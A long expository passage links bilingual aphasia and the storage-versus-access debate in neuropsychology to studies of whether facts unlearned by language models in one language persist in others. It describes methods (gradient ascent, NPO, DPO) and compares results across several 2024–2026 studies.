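Understanding a word takes fewer impulses than saying it. Paradis thinks this is probably because the sound of the word supplies some of them, whereas a speaker has to generate them all. This would explain why people who have not used a language for a long time may still understand it but no longer speak it spontaneously. He suggests that brain damage can have a similar effect by raising the thresholds of a whole language. If they rose only moderately, the patient would stop speaking the language but still understand it, like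 the Galician woman.

The hypothesis is less helpful in A.D.'s case. It can describe her changes as a rise in one language's thresholds and a fall in the other's, but it doesn't explain why they happened. If anything, a day of speaking French should have lowered the French thresholds and made French easier the next day, but French became harder.

Her translations are also hard to explain by thresholds. An Arabic word may have given its French equivalent the extra activation it needed. But her Arabic thresholds were low on those days, since she was speaking Arabic, so translating from French into Arabic should have been even easier.

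### Holding the other language back

David Green proposed a different explanation in 1986. He assumed that both languages compete when a bilingual person speaks. To name a picture in French, a speaker of Arabic and French has to keep the Arabic name from coming out, which Green calls external suppression. To translate an Arabic word into French, she has to stop herself from repeating the Arabic word, which he calls internal suppression. Each kind of suppression draws on a limited resource that runs down with use and then builds up again.

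Suppose A.D. is having a French day. Speaking French uses up her ability to suppress Arabic names, and translating into Arabic uses up her ability to avoid repeating French words. The next day both abilities have run low, so Arabic names get in the way when she tries to speak French, and she repeats the French word instead of translating it into Arabic. She can still speak Arabic and translate into French, because she has hardly used the resources for those tasks. When those resources run low, the pattern reverses again.

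Green's account explains everything that Paradis's hypothesis leaves out, but it needs a separate resource for each task in each language, so it uses four resources to explain four results. It is also unclear why the resources for translation would run down, since A.D. presumably did little translating outside the tests. Green's account came four years after the report on A.D., so it did not predict her pattern.

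Other patients give some independent evidence that control of language can fail by itself. Sajid and colleagues mention S.J., a speaker of Friulian and Italian who could still process clauses in both languages but kept switching into Friulian, even with people who understood only Italian.

Radman, Mouthon and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of the Cognitive Control System in Recovery from Bilingual Aphasia*, scanned the brains of five patients while they named pictures in each language, about one month and four months after a stroke. Three patients improved in both languages, one only in the first language and one only in the second. Connections between language and control areas were stronger for the language that recovered better. With only five patients, this is suggestive at best, and the stronger connections may be a result of the better recovery rather than its cause.

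If patients lose a language through poor control, they might also have trouble with control in other tasks. The evidence is mixed. Radman and colleagues cite a woman who, after a stroke, spoke her second language better than her more familiar first one, but did normally on a test of switching between rules for sorting cards. She took the test a year after the stroke, so she may have recovered from an earlier control problem. Radman and colleagues also cite a French and Dutch speaker who had more trouble with Dutch and did poorly on a test of ignoring distractions.

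Research on healthy bilinguals has not settled whether they suppress one language to speak the other. *Do bilinguals inhibit one language to speak another?* (Samuel, 2016) reviews the experiments. In a well-known one, Meuter and Allport (1999) asked people to name numerals while switching between languages. Participants took longer to switch into their stronger language than into their weaker one, as one would expect if they had been suppressing the stronger language more and needed time to release it.

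But other researchers have found equal delays in both directions. Finkbeiner and colleagues also found that switching slowed people more for easy words than for hard ones in an experiment entirely in English, so unequal delays may have little to do with suppressing a language. Samuel concludes that suppression is unlikely to be the only way people control their languages.

Green has since refined his view. In *Language control in bilinguals* (2013), he and Abutalebi propose that people's control processes adapt to the situations in which they usually speak. According to Samuel, they think people who often mix languages within a sentence need little suppression. If so, Green's explanation would fit a patient who had always kept her languages apart better than one who had mixed them freely.

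### A simulated patient

Sajid, Green and colleagues tested whether a computer model could reproduce A.D.'s pattern if they disturbed only its control of language. The model had 12 concepts, such as a hat and a parrot, each with a word in two languages. In each trial it received a picture or a spoken word, inferred the task and which language to use, and chose a language for its answer.

The model does this by adjusting its beliefs *Q*(*s*) about the state of the world *s*, which includes the task, the concept and the languages. It looks for the beliefs that give the lowest value of

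*F* = *D*[*Q*(*s*) ‖ *P*(*s*)] − *E*[log *P*(*o* | *s*)]

where *o* is what it sees and hears. The term *D* measures how far its beliefs have moved from its prior expectations *P*(*s*). The term *E* is the average, over its current beliefs, of how well they predict *o*. The best beliefs therefore explain the evidence without departing from expectations more than necessary.

The simulated lesion reduced the precision of *P*(*o* | *s*) for one language. When precision is low, different states predict nearly the same sights and sounds, which therefore provide little evidence about which language to use. Sajid and colleagues treat this as a loss of control because the concepts and their words remain intact.

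The simulation covered nine days of 30 trials each, testing naming, repetition and translation. Low precision alternated between the two languages, and precision eventually returned to normal in both. On the third day the model could name pictures only in its second language and translate only into its first. On the fourth day it could name pictures only in its first language and translate only into its second. It could repeat words in both languages on both days. A copy of the model without the lesion made no mistakes.

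The researchers found that a single disturbance can impair naming in one language and translation into the other while sparing repetition. This is simpler than Green's four separate resources. But they put in the alternation themselves, so it is not a finding, and what makes the disturbance move from one language to the other remains open.

The model can also fail in only one way, by answering in the wrong language. When it could not name a picture in its first language, it gave the name in its second, and when it could not translate a word, it answered in the language of the original. Grosjean describes A.D.'s Arabic on a French day as poor and not fluent. The model could not reproduce this because it only chooses between languages and has no separate step for finding a word. For the same reason, it could not show whether a problem with finding words might also produce her pattern.

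Sajid and colleagues say that their lesion is enough to produce the pattern, but that other changes to the model might produce it equally well. They link precision to acetylcholine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another, and suggest drug studies of recovering patients to test this link.

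## What success by another route proves about storage

A.D. lost her French one day and had it back the next, so her injury cannot have destroyed it. Most cases are less clear. A patient or a model fails by one route but succeeds by another, and researchers have to work out what the success shows about the underlying knowledge.

### Lost or out of reach

A person has a storage loss for a piece of knowledge if she no longer holds it, so that no question, cue or change of route can bring it out. She has an access failure if she still holds it but cannot reach it by at least one route. Both terms apply to one piece of knowledge at a time, so the same patient may have a storage loss for what she knew about zebras and an access failure for what she knows about horses. She may also have lost only part of what she knew about zebras, and still know that a zebra is an animal.

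Some neuropsychologists use "access" more narrowly. In *Semantic refractory access disorders*, Warrington, Crutch and colleagues (2007) reserve it for knowledge that is temporarily unavailable because activity within the store is unstable. They explicitly exclude failures to pass information from one part of the mind to another, so a stroke that cut the path from vision to meaning would cause an access deficit under the broader definition above but not under theirs. The difference matters because an unstable store should give different results on different days, while a cut path should fail every time.

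The standard example of storage loss is semantic dementia, in which the front parts of both temporal lobes waste away. Patients have trouble understanding spoken and written words, pictures, everyday sounds, smells and things they touch. They also have trouble naming, defining, drawing and using objects, though their eyesight and reasoning hold up well.

Jefferies and Lambon Ralph (2006), in *Semantic impairment in stroke aphasia versus semantic dementia*, compared ten people with semantic dementia to ten people who had poor comprehension after a stroke. Both groups did several tasks with the same 64 things. They named pictures, picked one of ten pictures on hearing a name, and chose which of four things went best with another, such as a cactus with a camel.

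The patients with semantic dementia who did badly on one kind of test also did badly on the others. Of 16 correlations between tests of association and tests of matching words or sounds, 15 were highly significant. Among the stroke patients, only one correlation came close to that level of significance. The patients with semantic dementia also tended to fail on the same things in every test, as one would expect if they had lost the knowledge that all the tests required.

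### Telling them apart by the pattern of failure

In 1979 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice proposed criteria for deciding whether a patient has lost knowledge or cannot reach it. They and others later extended the list.

| What the examiner does | Storage loss | Access failure |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about the same items again | The same items fail | Different items fail |
| Compares common and rare words | Rare words fail much more often | Little difference |
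| Gives a cue, such as the first sounds of a name | Little help | Often brings out the name |
| Asks the next question sooner | Little difference | More failures |

They also counted it as a sign of storage loss if a patient kept the general category of a thing but lost the details.

Some patients fit the table well. In 1996 Warrington and Cipolotti compared four people who had semantic dementia with a stroke patient and a tumour patient. All six did about equally badly at matching words to pictures. Those with semantic dementia failed more consistently on the same items and did much worse with rare words, but a faster pace made no difference to them. The other two were less consistent and did not do much worse with rare words, but they did do worse at a faster pace.

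Jefferies and Lambon Ralph found a similar contrast between semantic dementia and stroke patients in the effects of familiarity and cues. On every test, the patients with semantic dementia did better with the 20 most familiar items than with the 20 least familiar, while familiarity made no difference to the stroke patients. On a separate naming test, hearing the first sounds of a word helped every stroke patient name more items, usually many more, but did not help three other people with semantic dementia.

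Each criterion has weaknesses, though. The stroke patients did fail on the same items when only the format of the test changed, from words to pictures. Jefferies and Lambon Ralph attribute this to some questions being harder than others. People rarely think about why a camel goes with a cactus, and a patient who has trouble working out the connection will have trouble in either format. So an examiner who repeats one kind of test may mistake a hard question for lost knowledge. A permanently cut path would also look like lost knowledge, because the patient would fail on the same items by that route every time.

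The lack of a frequency effect is also ambiguous. *The contribution of executive control to semantic cognition* suggests that common things have more associations, which may make it harder to pick out the relevant one. For a patient with poor executive control, this difficulty could cancel the advantage of familiarity.

Cues have a different problem because they provide part of the answer. Someone who remembered only that the picture showed a striped animal might work out "zebra" from its first sounds. But cues helped people with semantic dementia very little, which suggests that this doesn't happen often, at least when the loss is severe.

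The signs of access failure also don't always occur together. In *Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia*, patients repeatedly matched items from a small set of related things, so that the right answer on one trial became a wrong one on the next. Some patients get worse as this kind of test goes on, and researchers had treated that decline as a sign of access failure. In this study, only patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, got worse. The others also had trouble with meaning, and researchers think that they too have trouble reaching knowledge they still have. A patient can therefore lack one of the classic signs of access failure without having lost stored knowledge.

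### Criteria that depend on a theory

In 1993 Rapp and Caramazza made a more general objection. They accepted that the distinction between access and storage could be useful, but argued that no one could apply it without a theory of how people store and retrieve knowledge. They also found the evidence from patients unconvincing.

A half-damaged store illustrates their point about theory. If each fact were either present or absent, like a file on a disk, a patient who had lost one would fail to recall it every time. But if a fact depended on many weak connections, a patient who had lost half of them might recall it on some days and not on others. The same inconsistency would count as access failure on the first theory and as partial storage loss on the second. The effect of frequency is just as hard to interpret, because on Paradis's hypothesis rarely used words have higher thresholds and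 should be harder to reach even if the speaker has lost nothing.

Gotts and Plaut replied in 2002 with a theory explicit enough to simulate. When a nerve cell signals repeatedly, its connections to other cells weaken for a short time, an effect called synaptic depression. Certain brain chemicals normally limit this weakening. In Gotts and Plaut's artificial neural network, damaging the connections that held the meanings produced the signs of storage loss. Disrupting the chemical control let the connections weaken too much after each use, which produced the signs of access failure. The network then needed time to recover, so it did worse when items came quickly, and it could fail on an item it had just got right.

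This reply gives the criteria the theoretical basis that Rapp and Caramazza had asked for, but the criteria still depend on the theory, because another network might behave differently. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* tested several kinds of simulated damage on two existing models. The kind of damage affected the symptoms in one model but not in the other. Even in the first, the results depended on the structure of its training examples.

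In *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, Rogers, Patterson and colleagues (2015) think that the sharp line between storage and retrieval comes from comparing the mind to a digital computer. In a network, the same connections hold knowledge and help to retrieve it. The researchers still distinguish damage to those connections from poor control over which knowledge becomes active, but they expect the two to have partly similar effects. Either can make closely related things harder to tell apart, so losing details while keeping the category is weak evidence for storage loss.

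None of the criteria is reliable on its own. They are most useful when used together and when the examiner compares several kinds of test.

### From a success to a store

A second route seems to offer a more direct answer. Suppose a patient cannot name a hammer by sight, route A, but can name it by touch, route B. She must hold the name somewhere, so her failure by sight is an access failure. The argument is attractive, but it depends on more than one success:

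1. She could once name the hammer by route A, and now she cannot.
2. She can name it by route B.
3. She could not do this unless she still held the knowledge.
4. Route B requires as much of that knowledge as route A does.
5. Both routes draw on the same store.

If all five are true, the conclusion follows. If one is false, the same test results can have another explanation.

**Route A may never have worked.** Warrington and Shallice (1984) faced a version of this problem in *Category Specific Semantic Impairments* with J.B.R., who had lost much of his knowledge of living things after a brain infection. They asked him to define 12 words from each of 26 categories. He defined only 4 of the 12 metals. From his scores on other equally common words, they expected between 9 and 10, so he seemed to have lost more than half. But a healthy person of the same age and occupation defined only 6. With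 fruit, J.B.R. scored 0 and the healthy person 9, which is much better evidence of a loss.

Scores from before the loss exclude this explanation. Where there are none, as with most patients, a similar healthy person is the closest substitute.

**The patient may have worked out the answer from other knowledge.** Rogers and colleagues note that people with semantic dementia often still know that a camel has a mouth after forgetting that it has a hump. They need not remember anything about camels to say so, since nearly every animal has a mouth. Such guesses can also be wrong. S.B.Y., another of Warrington and Shallice's patients, defined a wasp as a "bird that flies".

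To rule out reconstruction, the examiner must compare the patient with someone who has the related knowledge but never learned the fact. If people who have never heard of an animal can answer 40% of the questions about it from a picture, a patient who scores 40% has shown no memory of it. The equivalent for a model is a copy trained the same way but without the facts in question. Arbitrary facts, such as an invented person's date of birth, also help because they are hard to infer.

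**The other route may be easier.** AT, one of Jefferies and Lambon Ralph's patients with semantic dementia, named only 17 of 64 pictures. But on hearing each name, AT picked the right picture from ten related ones 57 times out of 64. AT had probably lost some details of the things pictured, and what remained was often enough to choose a picture but not to produce a name. This is more likely than AT knowing nearly all of these things and only being unable to retrieve their names, because semantic dementia is the standard example of storage loss.

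The control here is to match the two routes for difficulty, including the items, the form of answer and the number of choices. Similar scores in healthy people don't establish that match. They averaged 62.3 out of 64 at naming these pictures and 63.7 at matching them to words, but patients with semantic dementia averaged 27 and 46. When healthy people score close to perfect on both tasks, one task can still be much more sensitive to partial loss.

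A better comparison would be with patients who have lost some of the knowledge itself. If a patient's gap between routes is no larger than theirs, the gap is no reason to think she has anything other than a partial storage loss.

**There may be a second copy.** If the brain keeps one record for sight and another for touch, a stroke could destroy the first and leave the second. The patient would still know what a hammer is called but couldn't name one by sight, because the visual record was destroyed, not because sight had lost its path to a shared record.

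Warrington and Shallice tried to detect separate stores by checking whether patients failed on the same items from one test to another. They showed J.B.R. and S.B.Y. 40 drawings, mostly of objects, and also asked them to define the names. They measured consistency with a coefficient that ranges from 0, when results on one occasion do not predict those on the other, to a maximum of 0.71. For J.B.R. it was 0.61 between two sessions with the pictures, but 0.26 between the pictures and the names. So he could consistently recognise a thing from its picture and consistently fail to define its name, or the reverse. They concluded that he had a visual store and a verbal store, both damaged.

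The evidence is less consistent for S.B.Y. His figure between pictures and names was 0.15 in one session but 0.49 in the next, as high as his figure between two sessions with the pictures. A single store with two damaged paths could also explain the low figures, if each path failed for different items. Jefferies and Lambon Ralph's patients with semantic dementia failed on much the same items with pictures as with words, which fits a single store better.

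None of the three controls described so far fully excludes a second copy. Matching difficulty does not address the possibility, and a comparison with someone who never learned the fact shows only that at least one copy exists. Scores from before the loss can help if the experimenter also controls how the fact was learned. If someone learned the name of an unfamiliar tool only by touch and could then name it the first time she saw it, she probably had one record that she could reach through either sense, but her brain might have made another when she saw the tool.

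This explanation differs from the other three because a second copy means the knowledge is still there. If route A never worked, nobody has shown that anything was lost. If the answer was a reconstruction, or the task was too easy, the full knowledge may be gone. A doctor trying to find out which part of the brain has failed needs to rule out a second copy, but a developer who wants to know whether a model still holds a dangerous fact does not, because the model holds the fact even if it is in a second copy.

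### Measuring how much is left

Raw scores are a poor way to compare routes, because guessing is easier by some than by others and the routes may not have worked equally well to begin with. A fairer measure is the share of the original knowledge that each route still reaches:

*R* = (*after* − *n*) / (*before* − *n*)

Here *before* and *after* are the scores by that route before and after the loss, and *n* is the score of a person or model that never had the knowledge. A share of 1 means nothing has been lost by that route, and 0 means performance is no better than without the knowledge. If there is no such comparison, *n* can be the score expected from guessing, such as 25% with four choices, though this corrects only for chance and not for reconstruction.

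For example, suppose a model knows 100 made-up facts, and its developers then train it in English to forget them. The numbers here are invented.

| Route | Never taught | Before | After | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, free answer | 0 | 90 | 18 | 0.20 |
| English, four choices | 35 | 95 | 47 | 0.20 |
| French, four choices | 35 | 95 | 65 | 0.50 |
| Turkish, free answer | 10 | 12 | 11 | 0.50 |

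The model has kept half of what it knew, as measured by questions in French. This estimate uses an untaught model's score as the baseline, because that model can work out some of the answers and scores ten points above chance. Dividing the score of 65 by the original 95 would give 68%, and correcting only for guessing would give 57%.

The French test's four-choice format does not explain the gap, because the share in English is 0.20 with either four choices or free answers. French questions could still be easier in some other way. This is less likely because the French and English scores match both before training and for the untaught model, but it is still possible, since AT's case shows that tasks can look equal until knowledge is partly lost.

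The Turkish figure is also 0.50, but it is meaningless because the model had only a two-point advantage over one that had never learned the facts, and the sampling error in a score of 11 out of 100 is about three points. For French, the error in the score after training is nearly five points, which changes the share by only about 0.08. Researchers should therefore report the scores along with the share, and should not calculate a share for a route that barely worked in the first place.

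Clinicians have a related measure that needs no scores from before the illness. In *The semantic storage loss score*, Roncero, Nikelski and colleagues (2020) start with the pictures a patient cannot name. They calculate the proportion she can name after hearing the first sounds of the word, and the proportion of the rest she can point to after hearing the whole word. They average these two proportions with a score from a general test of mental ability. The result runs from 0 to 1, and a low score suggests storage loss.

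Among 28 people whose degenerative diseases began with language problems, those diagnosed with the form that corresponds to semantic dementia scored lowest. The scores also predicted how far activity had fallen in the front of the temporal lobes, which is some evidence that they measure what they should. But pointing is easier than naming, so a patient with a partial storage loss could score too high, as AT probably would. Someone can also do badly on the general test without having lost any knowledge of what things are.

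### One success against many failures

If knowledge is lost from storage, no route can reach it, so one success by any route shows that the item is still stored, however many other routes fail. This holds only if luck, inference or partial knowledge cannot explain the success. A person who knows nothing will pick the right answer from four a quarter of the time, so one correct choice is not enough. Producing an arbitrary name without being given options is much better evidence.

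Failure cannot prove that knowledge is gone, because an untried route or cue might still reach it. Jefferies and Lambon Ralph's stroke patients had trouble with words, pictures and sounds, and overall they scored about as badly as the patients with semantic dementia. An examiner who saw only the total scores could easily have concluded that both groups had lost the knowledge. Yet the stroke patients could often produce a name they had failed to find once they were given its first sounds.

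Repeated failures are stronger evidence that knowledge is gone from storage only if the routes tested are different enough. Someone who has lost her speech will fail every naming test, so three such failures are no more informative than one. A model's failure on ten slightly different wordings of the same question is weak evidence for the same reason.

The case for storage loss in semantic dementia is strong because patients fail tests that have little in common except the knowledge they require. Drawing a duck, recognising its quack and finding its name all require knowledge about ducks, but they use different senses and movements. Patients fail on the same items across tests, cues do not help, and those whose temporal lobes have shrunk more have lost more knowledge. No single result proves that a fact has gone, but it is hard to think of a better explanation for all of them.

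Even these patients may have some access failures. In *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory*, three patients consistently failed on some items but still knew others. They named far fewer of the things they still knew when they saw photographs of them for 20 milliseconds instead of 300, and the drop was larger than in people with Alzheimer's disease. The paper takes this as a sign of an additional access disorder. It could also mean that the patients' knowledge of these things had already begun to fade, so they needed a longer look to recognise them.

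## Facts unlearned in one language and asked for in another

Experimenters can choose which facts a language model learns and in which language. Several groups have used this control to test whether a fact unlearned in one language also disappears in others. Some report that the fact mostly remains available in the other languages, while others report that it is nearly always lost there too.

### What the languages share

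The evidence suggests that a language model's store of facts is partly shared between languages. If the model kept a separate store for each language, unlearning a fact in English would not affect the Turkish version. If it had one store for all of them, unlearning the fact in any language should remove it from every other.

Language models can often use in one language what they learned in another. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) trained copies of three models on facts, mostly about invented people. Each copy learned the facts in one of 27 languages and was then tested in up to 174 combinations of language and script. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens (pieces of text). Training raised this probability by 0.82 when the question and answer were both in the training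 language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by only 0.09 when the answer was in that other language too. The models could therefore often retrieve a fact when asked in another language, but they were much worse at giving the answer in that language.

Researchers can also compare the lists of numbers that a model computes for the same question in two languages. Xiang and colleagues found that these lists stayed about equally similar through most of the layers, then became less similar in the last ones when the model was about to answer in different languages. This fits the rough division of work among the layers described earlier, but the evidence is indirect, since even unrelated questions produce rather similar lists. Wendler and colleagues and Lim and colleagues think that the form the languages share in the middle layers is often close to English.

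Removing something from the model is a better test. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) used their method UNLEARN, which looks for the combinations of weights that a set of facts depends on and removes them. For the same facts in several languages, these combinations overlapped heavily. The model lost the facts in every language when they removed the part common to all of them, but when they removed only the part specific to one language, it lost the facts in that language and hardly any in the others. A fact therefore seems to depend on a large shared part and a smaller part for each language. This is somewhat like Plaut's network, in which one store had regions that served some routes more than others.

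### Three ways to train a model to forget

Most of the experiments use one of three loss functions or a close variant. In the formulas, *x* is a question from the forget set, *y* is its correct answer and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives that answer.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training:

loss = log *p*(*y* | *x*)

Training lowers the loss, so the correct answer becomes less and less probable. This loss has no lower limit. It is about −4.6 when the probability is 0.01 and about −9.2 when it is 0.0001. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and can badly damage its other abilities. A variant called gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on the retain set to counteract this damage.

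Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, makes the push fade. It compares the model with a frozen reference copy, which gives the answer the probability *p*ᵣ(*y* | *x*):

loss = (2/β) log[1 + (*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*ᵣ(*y* | *x*))^β]

This loss cannot fall below zero. The number β sets how quickly the push weakens. With β = 1, the value Farashah and colleagues used, the push is as strong as in gradient ascent when the model's probability equals the reference copy's. Once the model's probability has dropped to a hundredth of the reference copy's, the push is about 2% as strong.

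Neither of these losses specifies what the model should say instead. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does. It uses two replies to each question, a preferred one *y*⁺, such as "I'm not sure", and a dispreferred one *y*⁻, which is the correct answer:

loss = −log σ(β[log(*p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) / *p*ᵣ(*y*⁺ | *x*)) − log(*p*(*y*⁻ | *x*) / *p*ᵣ(*y*⁻ | *x*))])

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) converts any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable relative to the correct answer, compared with the same ratio in the reference copy. Xiang and colleagues drew the refusals from a pool of 100 so that the model would not just learn to repeat one sentence. NPO is DPO without the term for the preferred reply.

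None of these formulas includes a term for a second language. Training on English examples makes an English answer less probable, and any effect on the Turkish answer is a by-product of changing weights that the model uses for both languages. With DPO, a model that has learned to say "I'm not sure" about an author in English may also start saying it in Turkish without having lost any knowledge.

### Teaching, unlearning and asking in five languages

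Xiang and colleagues chose separately which language to teach the facts in, which to unlearn them in and which to ask about them in. They used TOFU, a standard set of 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, in English and in translation. German belongs to the same family as English and uses the same alphabet. Turkish shares only the alphabet, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither.

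The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B about all the authors in one language, then used DPO to make it unlearn the facts about two of them, 1% of the total. They repeated this with five different pairs. They scored replies with another model that judges whether two sentences imply each other, and its judgments agreed with those of human readers 89% of the time.

The table gives the scores when the researchers asked in the language of teaching, so every route in it worked well beforehand.

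| Taught and asked in | Before | Unlearned in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 86 | 76 | 80 | 77 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 | 5 | 84 | 84 | 88 |
| German | 90 | 49 | 87 | 4 | 80 | 82 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 | 89 | 84 | 5 | 92 |
| Turkish | 99 | 44 | 82 | 70 | 83 | 4 |

Unlearning facts in the language they were taught in nearly always worked. Unlearning them in another language usually did much less, though English was sometimes an exception. Unlearning in English lowered scores from 99 to 44 for facts taught in Turkish and from 90 to 49 for facts taught in German, but it barely affected facts taught in Russian and had no effect on those taught in Chinese.

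The Turkish result is odd because this model scored only 11 when asked in English before unlearning. It could rarely give the English answers it was then trained not to give, yet its Turkish score fell by more than half after that training. Xiang and colleagues suggest that an English question still reached the fact inside the model, although the model could not express the answer in English, and that unlearning disturbed what the two languages shared.

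For facts taught in English, the results in the other languages provide very little evidence about transfer, because Qwen scored only 10 to 15 in those languages before any unlearning.

### A fairer test with Gemma

Gemma2-9B, the other model in the study, carried facts across languages much better. After lessons in English alone, it already answered well in German.

| Facts taught in English only | English | German | Russian | Turkish | Chinese |
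|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 97 | 86 | 47 | 31 | 12 |
| After unlearning in English | 3 | 13 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| After unlearning in German | 43 | 37 | 34 | 26 | 32 |

In this case, unlearning in English also affected German. The German score fell from 86 to 13, so at most 15% of it remained. This is a fairer test than the one on Qwen because the model could recall the facts in German before unlearning. It also hadn't been taught them in German, which could have left a second copy.

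Xiang and colleagues ran the Gemma experiment only once, and some of its results are hard to explain. Unlearning in German lowered the English score slightly more than the German one, and it raised the Chinese score from 12 to 32. A drop of 73 points in German is unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of 10 or 20 points between cells may be.

Facts seem harder to remove when a model has learned them in several languages. When Gemma had learned the facts only in Chinese, unlearning in English lowered its Chinese score from 91 to 49. When it had learned them in all five languages, the Chinese score fell only from 90 to 79. One possible reason is that learning a fact in English and in Chinese leaves partly separate records, and unlearning in English mainly affects the English one. Qwen's results don't support this, since its Chinese score hardly changed in either case.

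### Asking in German and answering in English

After Qwen learned the facts in English, Xiang and colleagues asked it about them in German and told it to answer in English, which raised its score by 61 points. If it started from the 11 points it had in the main experiment, it reached about 72, much closer to the 93 it scored when both question and answer were in English.

The model therefore had trouble producing the German answer, which in a patient would look more like anomia than optic aphasia. To confirm this, one would also need to ask in English for a German answer. If the model failed at that too, the problem would be with German answers in general, not just with one combination of question and answer languages.

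The comparison with anomia is limited, because anomia is the loss of an ability and this model had never learned to give these answers in German. It is more like someone who has read about an author only in English and struggles to talk about him in German. The German gain was also the largest among the 20 language pairs, and the others ranged from 5 to 33 points.

Unlearning also tended to spread more between pairs of languages with large gains, with a correlation of 0.50. This fits the idea that unlearning spreads through meanings the languages share. But the researchers apparently measured the gains before unlearning, so the gains are not evidence that a model can give an unlearned answer when allowed to use another language.

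In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B facts in ten languages, made it unlearn some of them in one language, and then asked about them in that language but required the answer in another. This requirement lowered the average overlap between the reply and the correct answer from 0.066 to 0.024, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores also fell for facts the model was supposed to keep, so the requirement itself made answering harder.

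The two results are compatible. Qwen had learned the facts in one language and did better when it could answer in that language. Llama had been trained to answer in the language of the question in all ten languages, so switching only made the task harder.

### How far does unlearning spread?

Choi and colleagues, who were the first to study the problem, found in 2024 that unlearning in English had only a weak effect in other languages, and proposed a method designed for several languages at once. In a paper that first appeared the same year, Lu and Koehn taught models false information in one language and found that it spread to others. Unlearning in English did not remove it from those other languages.

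Choi and colleagues' method has performed fairly well in later testing. In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught models facts in four languages, used the same four for unlearning, and compared the method with three others designed without regard to language. Choi and colleagues' method came first in 58 of 84 comparisons in those languages, and its lead was larger in four other languages used for neither teaching nor unlearning.

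On how far unlearning usually spreads, the later studies disagree.

| Study | Share of facts to forget | What the researchers scored | Effect in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farashah and colleagues | 1% | Probability of the correct answer | Mostly small |
| Xiang and colleagues | 1% | Meaning of the reply | From none to nearly complete |
| Lizzo and Heck | 10% | Resemblance to a model that never learned the facts | Passed with one method only |
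| Skow and colleagues | 10% | Probability of the correct answer | At least 90% removed in 18% to 71% of languages, depending on the method |
| Shao and colleagues | 50% | Wording of the reply | Nearly complete on average |

They used different models as well, so no single difference can explain the whole disagreement.

### Method and amount

How much forgetting carries over to other languages depends on the method, even when the amount of forgetting in the language of unlearning is the same. Skow and colleagues stopped each method once it had removed 95% of what the lessons had added in that language. When they asked questions and scored answers in other languages, RMU had removed 64%, a simplified form of NPO 82%, and gradient difference 110%.

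A figure above 100% means that the correct answer had become less probable than in a model that had never learned it. This overshoot suggests that forgetting under gradient difference spreads to other languages partly because the method damages the model generally. The percentages also call for caution because the lessons had added so little in most other languages. When a model has gained only 0.09, the 36% of that gain left by RMU is a small amount of knowledge.

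Xiang and colleagues also found large differences between methods. They repeated their experiment with NPO and gradient ascent, apparently on Gemma, since the starting scores are identical. For facts taught in Chinese and unlearned in English, the score fell from 91 to 49 with DPO, to 37 with NPO and to 12 with gradient ascent.

Farashah and colleagues, by contrast, describe the spread as largely independent of the method. They taught Aya-Expanse 8B the TOFU facts in ten languages and compared three unlearning methods, whose results across language pairs correlated at 0.77 to 0.92. But these correlations show only that the same pairs tend to have the most transfer under each method. One method could still remove far more than another in every pair.

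Shao and colleagues paired each fact to be forgotten with a similar one to be kept, for instance about Hurricane Helene and Hurricane Milton. After unlearning with NPO in one language, scores in the other nine fell from 0.77 to 0.11 for the facts to be forgotten and from 0.76 to 0.39 for those to be kept. Much of the spread of forgetting to other languages was therefore a loss of knowledge about similar things, or of the ability to answer at all.

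Shao and colleagues call the forgetting incomplete because scores were higher in other languages than in the language of unlearning, where the model scored 0.08 after NPO. However, a model that had never learned the facts scored 0.21. By that standard, no method left any knowledge in the other languages on average, although some survived in certain language pairs. For example, after unlearning in Bengali with gradient difference, the model still scored 0.52 in English.

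They also tried the opposite, making a model forget facts in one language while keeping them in the other nine. All six methods failed, because the facts largely disappeared in all ten languages. The training used examples in only one language, so nothing in it required the model to keep the facts in the others.

The share of facts to forget may explain part of the contrast with Xiang and Farashah. Removing half of what a model has just learned probably takes larger changes to the weights than removing 1%, and larger changes are more likely to affect other languages. But *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) found some evidence against this. NPO removed facts less consistently across languages as the share grew, and the measure of how far facts persisted was at most 0.18 for the smallest share but reached 0.44 for larger ones.

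How far unlearning spreads across languages also depends on what the model has to unlearn. Farashah and colleagues also trained Aya, in English, to answer "Unknown" instead of choosing a national stereotype in multiple-choice questions. It then chose stereotypes much less often in all ten languages, even though its unlearning of facts had mostly stayed within one language. Perhaps it had learned a general habit of choosing "Unknown", which transfers to other languages more easily than the loss of a particular fact. If so, the stereotypes may still be in the model.

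### Similar languages and common languages

Unlearning tends to spread further between similar languages, but researchers disagree about which kind of similarity matters. In Xiang and colleagues' results for Qwen, sharing an alphabet seems to matter more than belonging to the same language family. Unlearning in English lowered the score by 55 points in Turkish, which shares English's alphabet but not its family, and by 10 points in Russian, which shares its family but not its alphabet. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only one language of each kind.

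Farashah and colleagues found that similarity of grammar was the best predictor, ahead of similarity in the sounds the languages use. The correlation was 0.35 to 0.40, so grammar accounts for only about 12% to 16% of the variation between language pairs.

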